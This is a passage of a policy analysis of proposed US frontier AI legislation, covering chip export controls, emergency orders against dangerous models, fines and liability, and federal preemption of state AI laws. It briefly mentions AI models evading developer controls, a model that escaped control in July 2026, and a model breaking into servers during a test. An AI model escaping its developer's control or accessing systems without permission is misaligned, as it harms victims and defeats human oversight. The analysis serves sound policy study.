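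The bill lets American providers skip the ownership check for foreign companies that order through American subsidiaries, the customers for whom the check would be most useful. If a company in Shenzhen rents 20,000 chips for five months in its own name, the provider has to record who owns it and may have to report the order. If the company first sets up a Delaware subsidiary to place the order, the provider can skip the check, because the bill treats any entity organized under American law as a United States person.

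The rule is also too broad in some ways. It has no minimum purchase, so a small web host would have to ask a Canadian student about beneficial ownership before renting out a $5 server. One of the export categories the bill uses to define covered chips includes electronics that have little to do with AI, such as radiation-hardened parts for satellites. It would make more sense to check every customer, American or foreign, whose order is large enough to matter. That would still miss someone who rents 16 chips to run a stolen model, but no rule could catch that customer without also covering many ordinary businesses.

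### Monitoring and export controls

A customer who passes an identity check at the time of sale can later resell the chips or use them for something else. The U.S. Senate text of the Risk Evaluation Act would require the Secretary of Energy to give Congress a plan that outlines proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, computing inputs and cloud use.

A cloud provider could, for example, flag any customer that kept 20,000 chips busy for several months, without reading the customer's data. It would notice the Delaware subsidiary as easily as a foreign company. Such monitoring would also cover the smaller data centers that the Romney bill leaves out. But the pattern of a company's computing can reveal when its next model is due, and many customers would object to the government receiving that information continuously. The bill requires only proposals for monitoring,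 based on the testing program's findings on how computing power relates to a system's abilities, and Congress would have to pass another law to start any monitoring.

The 2023 outline from the Office of Senator Blumenthal calls for Congress to use export controls and sanctions to limit transfers of advanced models, hardware and related equipment to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. Such rules are familiar for chips but harder to apply to models, because a spy who steals weights is already breaking the law, and a developer who publishes weights makes them available in every country at once. A strict export ban on a model would therefore also ban publishing it, which the outline doesn't discuss.

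The executive branch can already control exports of chips and technology, and the Trump administration applied that power to a model in June 2026. Congress mainly needs a new law if it wants stricter controls than the president does.

### Chip controls in the defense bill

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy, every year for more than half a century. Because the bill is almost certain to pass, members often attach proposals that would never get a vote of their own. By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add three China-focused export control measures: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the measures a new escalation in the US-China technology rivalry.

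The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). The administration was less enthusiastic about tighter controls. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, ABC News reported in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

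Tim Scott (R-S.C.), who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signaled his support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the measures in the defense bill before Scott gave his support, which was the last approval they needed. Congress still had to release the final text and vote on it.

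According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act would ban chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line from sale to China and certain other countries for at least 18 months. The administration decides case by case whether China may buy the H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. For the newer chips, the act would take that decision away from the president.

To combat smuggling, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips have a security mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, this could be a physical inspection or a technical check, such as having the chip answer a signal from a server in a known place. If a chip sold to Singapore answers a server there within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometers, and therefore outside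 mainland China, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, since the network may just be busy, but it would give officials a reason to visit.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, also thinks a year is too long to wait. The first objection is good, but Commerce might fix the problem itself, because "periodic" does not rule out unannounced visits. The year is a maximum, so Commerce could act sooner.

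Chip controls would limit what a foreign laboratory could do with a stolen model but would not prevent the theft. The laboratory could run one copy on 16 smuggled chips, but it would need 160,000 to run 10,000 copies at once, each on its own set.

These measures had two advantages over bills that tell American companies how to test their own models. They fit easily into a defense bill because they are about a foreign rival, and the Commerce Department already has an office that enforces export controls. Among the frontier bills' safeguards, weight security is probably the best suited to a defense bill, since it protects American companies from foreign spies and the National Security Agency would help write the standards. The sponsors could offer section 7 of the Romney bill as an amendment to the next one. It would also complement the chip controls, because a foreign laboratory that cannot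 buy enough chips to train a model has more reason to steal one.

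## Emergency orders, penalties and liability

A developer can secure its model's weights, pass its audits and still learn months after release that the model is dangerous. The Romney bill gives the government no clear way to reconsider the model at that point, but Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

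In the July text from Representative Trahan's office, an order can cover a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment, so the Secretary could stop a training run. Orders can apply to every frontier developer, including Birch, the invented company that earns too little for most of the bill's other duties to apply. They can also be narrow. If Alder's newest model were good at attacking the equipment that controls power grids, the Secretary could ban it for anonymous customers only and let electric utilities keep using it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

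The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, a risk is imminent as soon as that chance exists, even if the disaster could be years away. A judge would probably require more, since this reading leaves the word "imminent" with almost no effect. Congress could settle the question by requiring that the harm itself be likely to happen soon.

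### From the first order to the courtroom

Suppose a utility's engineers warn the Commerce Department in late April about Alder's model. The Secretary consults the Under Secretary for AI Security, who has no veto, and makes a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. Alder would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard before any order. The bill sets no minimum time for these steps, and the Secretary can skip them by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to allow them. The Secretary does so and serves a provisional order on 1 May.

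| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 May (day 0) | The provisional order takes effect. Alder must promptly get a chance to fix the problem |
| 4 May (day 3) | Deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees |
| 11 May (day 10) | Last day for Alder to request a hearing, which it does |
| 10 June (day 40) | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary upholds the order |
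| 12 June (day 42) | The Secretary issues a final order, and Alder can now sue |
| 15 June (day 45) | The provisional order would have lapsed by now without a final order |
| 10 September | The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it |
| 9 December | A full 90-day renewal lapses, unless the Secretary renews it again |

The hearing deadline is largely self-enforcing. If the Secretary hasn't decided by 15 June, the provisional order lapses. The Secretary then can't issue a second provisional order based on the same facts, or a final order, because a final order requires a provisional order still in force. Alder can also speed up the decision by requesting the hearing. If it does so on 1 May, the Secretary has to decide by 31 May, and the provisional order lapses a week after the decision.

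At the hearing, the Secretary must give Alder the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that term. A final order and every renewal also need a written finding with facts and reasons. The finding must include a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has published methods for assessing that kind of risk. This creates a bad incentive, because a Secretary who never publishes methods has less to prove.

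Alder could probably get the order lifted fastest by fixing the model. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. If Alder builds a filter that blocks attacks on grid equipment, it can apply to have the order lifted. The Secretary then has 14 days to answer and must lift the order if Alder has met the criteria.

A lawsuit would take longer. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can hear one. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, but the bill gives no deadline for a judgment. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, the judge mostly checks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly, so a Secretary could be wrong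 about the model and still win. The losing side has 30 days to appeal.

### Modified and derived models

An order covers the model it names and any model made by changing that model's weights. Otherwise, Alder could avoid the order by retraining the model slightly and releasing it under a new name. The bill's examples of such changes include fine-tuning, merging two models, quantization (storing the weights with less precision) and pruning (removing some of them).

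Orders also cover derived models, which are trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, weights or internal workings. This closes a gap in the compute threshold. If Alder trained a small model on the named model's outputs using a hundredth of the threshold, the small model would not be a frontier model, but the order would still cover it.

The rule for derived models applies only to those developed after Alder receives the order. If Alder had finished the small model in April, the order would not automatically cover it. The Secretary can add models by amendment, but the bill describes the models to be named as "frontier" models, so a small one might not qualify. Congress should remove the date limit, since a model that copies a dangerous skill is just as dangerous if Alder developed it before receiving the order.

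The rule could also cover harmless models. Suppose Alder's next model learns largely from computer code that the restricted model wrote. An order about attacks on power grids would then apply to the new model, whether or not it is capable of such attacks. The Secretary can exempt derived models in the order, and should do so in a case like this.

An order binds Alder, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and helps Alder break it, such as a cloud company that keeps hosting the model. It does not bind someone unconnected to Alder who downloaded published weights last year.

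### What a president could no longer do

The exclusivity clause would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such a restriction only if it expressly referred to section 8. A developer could ignore an action that broke this rule, and could ask the court in Washington to block it.

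The clause seems aimed at episodes like the administration's use of export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026. Under section 8, a president who believed a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to leave the decision to the Secretary, who would need to give reasons, notify Congress and eventually defend the order in court.

Officials could fairly easily get around the clause by giving a different reason for their actions. It covers only actions they take "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could say that an export restriction was meant to preserve the American lead over China, or that the risk was serious but not yet imminent. Alder would then have to prove the real motive, which is hard to do without internal emails. The clause also oddly limits the president's other powers only when the danger is greatest.

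Some safety advocates worry that a law like this could leave the government weaker than it is now. Hashim made that argument in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) about a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, and considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's policies sensible and said the company had been advocating them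 since June.

The worry also applies to the FRONTIER Act, though less strongly. Its emergency power covers more dangers and applies to training as well as release, so most presidents would lose little by using it. But if a court read "imminent" strictly, a model too dangerous to ignore might fail the section 8 test, and officials would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

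### Fines and prison terms

The Senate text of the Risk Evaluation Act sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day and no maximum. The Romney bill sets a maximum of $1 million a day for breaking any provision. The FRONTIER Act has the same maximum for ordinary violations, but allows up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The table shows what a 30-day violation would cost Alder and a hypothetical market leader. Alder's $8 billion in revenue over 36 months averages about $219 million every 30 days. The market leader takes in $50 billion a year, or about $4.1 billion every 30 days.

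| Violation | Fine for 30 days | Share of Alder's revenue | Share of the leader's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act: refusing to participate, or deploying without participating | At least $30 million | At least 14% | At least 0.7% |
| Romney bill: any breach | Up to $30 million | Up to 14% | Up to 0.7% |
| FRONTIER Act: ordinary breach | Up to $30 million | Up to 14% | Up to 0.7% |
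| FRONTIER Act: defying an emergency order | Up to $300 million | Up to 137% | Up to 7.3% |

The FRONTIER Act's fines apply to each violation separately, so a company that broke three rules for a month could owe up to $90 million. But the ordinary fines would do little to deter the market leader. If it could gain $200 million by releasing a model a month before its rival, it might treat a $30 million fine as a business expense. The Risk Evaluation Act's minimum fine, by contrast, could be too harsh for a small developer. A startup that ignored a document request for a month would owe at least $30 million, and a judge could not go below that amount even if they thought it excessive.

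Fines based on revenue would work better for both. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. For the market leader, 3 percent of revenue is $1.5 billion.

Under the Senate text of the Romney bill, the Under Secretary would impose fines directly. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud through its own judges, because the accused had a right to a jury. A developer would probably make the same argument against the Under Secretary, but its success would depend on how closely the case resembled a traditional lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem by having the Attorney General go to court.

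Prison is a stronger threat than fines, because executives can't pass a prison term on to shareholders. Under the Romney bill, anyone who knowingly deploys a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited could get up to 10 years in prison. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who willfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to, could get up to 10 years and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The Risk Evaluation Act has no prison term.

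Few large companies would openly defy an emergency order under these rules, especially since the court must order compliance once the government shows a violation. The weak ordinary fines are a bigger problem because they are the main penalty for a missing safety framework or a late incident report, and the government may need those documents to notice an emergency.

### Powers short of an emergency

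Many serious problems are not emergencies. Under the July bill, Alder could keep selling a model for months after its verifier had called the safeguards inadequate, as long as the risk was not imminent. Trahan's November revision adds corrective orders, which could fill this gap if the government can issue one without proving an emergency. An order might require Alder to lower its lax nerve agent threshold from 50 percent to 10 percent within 60 days while the model stays on sale. The government could use such an order sooner than a shutdown because it costs the developer much less, and there would be time for a proper hearing first.

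The SAFE AI Act combines binding safety standards with an emergency power. In her office's November announcement, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This test sounds stricter than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending". A strict test makes sense in the SAFE AI Act because the government could use the ordinary standards for slower dangers. The announcement also promises civil penalties and due process, but gives no amounts or deadlines.

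The Senate draft of September 2026 instead starts from a general duty of care. According to Stan, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a model as unsafe, the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

They also seem to have had different dangers in mind. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote that the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats. Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. A blocking power limited to the two threats Cruz named would not cover a model that escapes its developer's control, as one did in July.

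A duty of care is flexible, since what counts as reasonable can change as safety methods improve. It would also require cheap precautions, such as the $2 million filter that Alder could skip under the FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs benefits against risks. But developers would not know in advance exactly what the law requires, and the first clear answer might come from a lawsuit after an accident.

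### Who pays for the harm

None of the fines would go to victims. A hospital that canceled a week of surgery because of an AI-assisted cyberattack would have to sue for compensation, and the law on such suits is unsettled.

The 2023 outline from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley has the broadest liability provisions. It proposes that Congress let people sue AI companies whose models invade their privacy, violate their civil rights or cause other harm that a court can recognize. It would also clarify that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, does not protect AI companies. The outline leaves open the hard question of whether a victim would have to prove that the company was careless. The July FRONTIER Act neither creates such a right to sue nor gives developers immunity.

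Many laws depend on what a person intended, which makes them harder to apply to autonomous models. The main federal computer crime statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. If a model breaks into a company's servers during a test and no employee meant it to, prosecutors may have nobody to charge, and the victim may be unable to sue under that statute. The SAFE proposal would reportedly make developers liable for acts of their models that nobody intended.

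Such a rule could impose strict liability, as courts already do for blasting with explosives, and make Alder pay for the damage however careful it had been. A negligence rule would make Alder pay only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions. Strict liability suits a break-in by an escaped model, since the victim did nothing to invite the risk and would struggle to prove what went wrong inside Alder. It is harder to justify when a criminal tricks a model into helping with a crime, because the criminal shares the blame and a developer that had to pay for every misuse might make its models refuse ordinary chemistry questions.

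A more basic limit of liability is that a company can't lose more than it has, however much damage it causes. Suppose Alder is worth $100 billion and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but Alder's own expected loss is only $1 billion. A $3 billion precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion but Alder's expected loss by only $0.5 billion, so the risk of lawsuits alone would not give Alder enough reason to pay for it. Compulsory insurance would help, although no insurer could cover the whole $1 trillion. Lawsuits are therefore most useful for smaller accidents, and emergency powers are most useful for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

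### Fast orders and slow courts

The case for acting on incomplete evidence is strong when a disaster could be enormous, because an agency that waited for proof would usually wait too long. Suppose that suspending Alder's model costs Alder and its customers $100 million a week. If the model is dangerous, it has a 2 percent chance each week of causing a $50 billion disaster, or $1 billion in expected damage a week. Suspending it is then worthwhile if the Secretary's suspicion is more than 10 percent likely to be right.

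A low standard of proof also helps a Secretary who wants to punish a company. The Secretary issues the provisional order, can choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision, and the president can fire the Secretary. The bill doesn't require the government to publish provisional orders or compensate a company for a mistaken one. Congress would know about an order within three days, which is a real check, but a majority friendly to the president might do nothing.

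The weakest part is the delay before court review, because courts can review a provisional order only after a final order follows it. A Secretary could suspend Alder's model on 1 May, just before a big launch, and let the order lapse on 15 June without issuing a final order. Alder could lose more than $300 million in sales, and no court could review whether the danger was real. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It is unclear whether this covers a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to retaliate for Alder's political views. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as blocking constitutional claims, so Alder might still get a hearing, but it would spend the first weeks arguing over whether the court could hear its claim.

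Aviation law has a better arrangement. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends an airline's certificate by emergency order, the airline can ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to decide within five days whether there is a real emergency. The full appeal can take up to 60 days. Congress could let the Washington court review a provisional order within 10 days while the order stays in force, so the government would lose no time in a real emergency. In 10 days, a judge couldn't settle a dispute about a model's hacking skills, but could often recognize an order with no serious evidence behind it.

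An emergency order has to name the developer and the model, so even an official ready to act the same day cannot issue one until the government knows both. When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in, it did not yet know that OpenAI was responsible. An emergency power would have been little use at that point, because the Secretary would not have known whom to serve.

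## Preemption of state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois already require AI developers to do much of what the FRONTIER Act would, and the July bill would have overridden those laws. Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme, so if Congress bars the states from regulating a subject, they can no longer enforce their rules on it. Even when a federal statute doesn't mention state law, courts set aside state rules that conflict with it.

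Congress can set a floor or a ceiling for state requirements. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed, like the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Under a ceiling, states can't require more than federal law does. Suppose federal law gives Alder, the larger of the two invented companies, 72 hours to report a theft of model weights, and a state gives it 24. Alder has to report to the state within 24 hours if the federal rule is a floor, but the state can't enforce its deadline if the rule is a ceiling.

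### The state laws at stake

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). Each large developer must publish and carry out a plan for reducing catastrophic risks (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). The plan includes much of the same content as a safety framework under the FRONTIER Act, and Bullock found that the June 2026 draft copied some of SB 53's provisions almost word for word.

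New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow the same model, but some of their requirements are stricter. The table draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
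| Outside audits of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership filings with the state | No | Yes | Yes |

All three laws are fairly modest. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while bills that matched existing industry practice became law. In California, Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, a year before signing SB 53.

### Attempts to stop the states first

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, except laws that made AI easier to deploy. Negotiators tried a five-year version, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

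According to Bullock, the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban "too blunt" and asked Congress to make developers disclose how they test powerful models, according to Biometric Update.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn. On 17 November, news broke that they were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, and President Trump publicly backed the idea the next day (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Congress enacted the bill in December without preemption. The bill did include a few restrictions on the military's and intelligence agencies' own use of AI, but Tech Policy Press's *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* calls these restrictions very limited.

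Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, a week before the defense bill became law. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so he used indirect means. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and states whose laws the administration considered onerous could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed the White House science office to recommend a federal law preempting state laws that conflicted with the administration's AI policy (Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The recommended law was to leave states free to protect children and to set rules for their own purchases of AI.

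Democrats and some Republicans from Trump's MAGA movement opposed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Despite the order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month.

### The June 2026 draft

The Great American AI Act draft paired preemption with federal duties for developers. Section 121 would have imposed a three-year ban on state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reported. OpenAI had proposed a similar arrangement two days earlier. Under its "reverse federalism" proposal, Congress would turn the leading state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

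Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety published so far, but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written. The argument for it was mostly that the federal government is better equipped than the states to regulate AI. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards, and the department has far more experience than any state agency in writing detailed technical rules. Bullock also thinks the government should start building expertise in AI before an emergency forces it to act.

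The harm would come from the number of state laws the draft displaced. It defined "development" to include choosing training objectives, training, fine-tuning, and deciding before release whether a model is safe enough. Bullock expects courts to look at a state law's practical effect as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, so California banned the sale of meat from animals too sick to walk. The Court struck down the sales ban because in practice it regulated slaughterhouses.

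By the same logic, a state rule about how companies offer chatbots to children could count as regulating development if a company could obey it only by retraining the model. Bullock was unsure whether child safety laws such as Idaho's would survive, and thought the draft would almost certainly displace these:

- a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material
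- California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data
- Colorado's SB 189, a milder replacement for its law on algorithmic bias
- some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan described a smaller effect. The only laws it listed for preemption were AB 2013 and part of another California law, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. It put SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 on a separate list of laws the draft would "federalize", though a federalized law would no longer bind anyone as state law. The office also promised that general laws against child sexual abuse material would survive. That promise may not protect Texas's AI law, which is aimed at developers and so isn't a general law.

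Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not yet passed. The draft would have stopped states from responding to new dangers in model development until about 2029, and states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. Trahan's office argued that the three-year limit would keep Congress engaged. It might, but Congress could also extend the ban when it expired. Bullock would have accepted a federal audit rule that displaced only state audit rules.

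House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Trahan had faced significant pushback over preemption before the text came out (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling.

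Industry groups were also unhappy, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock expected opposition from both parties and noted neither lead sponsor seemed to have their party leaders' support. Some prominent Republicans, including Senator Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, had already opposed earlier attempts to override state AI laws.

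### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The July bill came much closer to a one-to-one trade. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states and local governments from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification related to it, and reports of safety incidents. States could still do the following:

- apply general laws that don't target AI developers
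- regulate the companies and people who use AI systems, as long as this puts no duties on developers about building, testing or releasing a model
- protect minors from harm caused by AI systems
- set rules for the state government's own purchase and use of AI

Suppose one state requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish the results of its nerve agent tests every three months. Section 9 would displace this rule because it makes developers disclose test results about a catastrophic risk. Now suppose another state forbids hospitals to let an AI system change a patient's medication without a doctor's approval. That rule would survive because it binds the hospital and would not require Alder to change how it trains or tests the model it sells to the hospital.

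The first rule would have applied to Birch, the hypothetical company whose revenue is too low for the July bill to require a safety framework. Section 9 would stop any state from requiring one. It would be fairer to preempt state duties only for developers that have an equivalent federal duty.

A third kind of rule, the flat ban, is harder to classify because none of the three areas clearly covers it. For example, a state might make it illegal to release a model that helps beginners make nerve agents, without asking for reports or audits. Read literally, section 9 would let the state forbid Alder to release a dangerous model but not let it ask Alder how dangerous the model is. A developer would argue that the ban conflicts with the federal system, in which a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a court might agree.

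The word "new" is also a problem because it could mean either obligations that states create after the bill becomes law or any obligations beyond the federal ones. Under the first meaning, SB 53 and the other two laws would survive. The sponsors evidently wanted the second, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) names all three state laws as the clause's targets. Congress could prevent years of litigation by naming those laws in the statute.

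The July bill has no whistleblower protections of its own, but state protections would probably survive in either case, since an employee's report is not a disclosure by the developer. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the federal administration.

The narrower preemption won over some critics of the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, praised it in a statement on Capitol Releases. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still listed the preemption of state safeguards as controversial. The July clause would take less power from states than the June one, but it is harsher in one way because it has no end date and would apply until Congress changed the law.

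| Proposal | What states could not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforce most laws that restrict AI | Ten years, or five in the failed compromise |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Specifically regulate the development of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Put new duties on developers about catastrophic risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date |

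The unpublished Senate draft of September 2026 would also have overridden state AI laws, though press reports did not explain how broadly.

### One national rule

The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte defended the FRONTIER Act's uniform standard as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". Senator Cruz has made the same argument for federal rules. Developers usually sell one model in every state, so the strictest large state can set the rule for the whole country, even though people in other states can't vote there. Courts won't necessarily block a state law that affects other states, so a single national rule generally has to come from Congress. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms that kept pigs in very tight pens, even though most of those farms were in other states.

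The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on what the laws require. If 20 states each required Alder to pay for a separate $3 million audit, the total would be $60 million a year, or about 0.9 percent of its annual spending on AI development, which is wasteful but affordable. Contradictory rules would be worse, such as if one state required Alder to publish a test that another required it to keep secret. So far the three frontier laws are similar enough that a company can largely meet them with one set of documents.

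The cost argument is stronger for laws that apply to small companies. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so a startup or an open-source developer has to publish training data summaries just as OpenAI does. Trahan's office gave this as one reason for displacing the law. But section 9 of the July bill would preempt only laws about catastrophic risk, so it would leave much of this burden on the small companies that most need relief from differing state laws.

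Supporters of preemption also argue that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies while their Chinese rivals answer to one government. This argument is weak against the current frontier laws. Publishing a plan and reporting thefts takes some staff time, but none of the three laws makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model. The argument would be much stronger against a state licensing law that held up every release for several months, since one big state could then delay releases everywhere.

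### What would be lost in the meantime

State requirements would end before the federal ones began. Section 9 would take effect immediately, so if the president signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2027, developers could stop following their SB 53 plans that day, while their first federal frameworks would not be due until 1 July 2028. Illinois' audits would also end at once, although the federal ones could be a year away. One response to the bill, among the statements on Capitol Releases, calls for Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements are ready. Congress could easily arrange this by having Section 9 preempt each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins.

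The federal rules might also fail in court, which is why the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls displacing named state laws a bold bet. Courts usually strike down only the invalid part of a statute, so a judge could throw out the federal audit rules and leave the ban on state audits in force. Congress could remove this risk by adding a sentence that restores the states' power over any duty a court strikes down.

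An administration could cause a similar gap by doing very little. Bullock pointed out that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. If the department set weak minimum standards, state attorneys general could enforce only those standards, and state legislatures could not pass stronger ones. Under a federal floor, the department could still set weak standards, but states could adopt stronger ones.

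Preemption also ends state experiments that Congress might learn from. Most of the federal framework began as state law. If California had been unable to pass SB 53 in 2025, the House sponsors would have had no working example for their transparency rules.

### Stronger state laws stay

By early December 2026, the newest bill texts had shifted from limiting what states could require to setting a federal minimum. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act all leave stronger state laws in place. Under these bills, a state could require Birch to publish a safety framework, or give Alder only 24 hours to report a theft. It could also respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress.

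Someone will have to decide what counts as stronger. Illinois might require an audit by a firm that the developer chooses, while the revised FRONTIER Act has the government choose the evaluator. The federal review is more independent, but the Illinois audit might cover more developers. If both laws apply, two sets of auditors could ask Alder for the same records.

Congress and the states could avoid much of the duplication by accepting documents filed under each other's laws. SB 53 already allows this for incident reports. California's emergency services office can designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then satisfy California's requirement by following the federal rule. With a federal deadline of 72 hours and a Californian one of 15 days, Alder could meet both requirements with a single federal report.

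## Why none was enacted

The dispute over preempting state laws reduced support for the House drafts in both parties, but it cannot have stopped the earliest proposals. Congress had almost nothing to preempt in 2023 and 2024, because no state had a frontier AI safety law until California enacted SB 53 in September 2025.

None of the nine proposals is known to have reached a vote, which makes it harder to establish why none was enacted. A roll call shows who opposed a bill, but a committee chair can decline to schedule a markup without giving a reason. Much of the evidence therefore comes from what the people involved told reporters.

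### How much time each bill had

Blumenthal and Hawley released their licensing outline on 8 September 2023, and four days later their subcommittee held a public hearing on it, with witnesses including Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. The two senators never turned the licensing plan into a bill. Only the outline's passage on liability came near a vote. In December, Hawley sought unanimous consent for the Senate to pass a short bill denying AI companies the protection of Section 230. Unanimous consent lets a bill pass without a recorded vote if no senator objects, but Ted Cruz objected.

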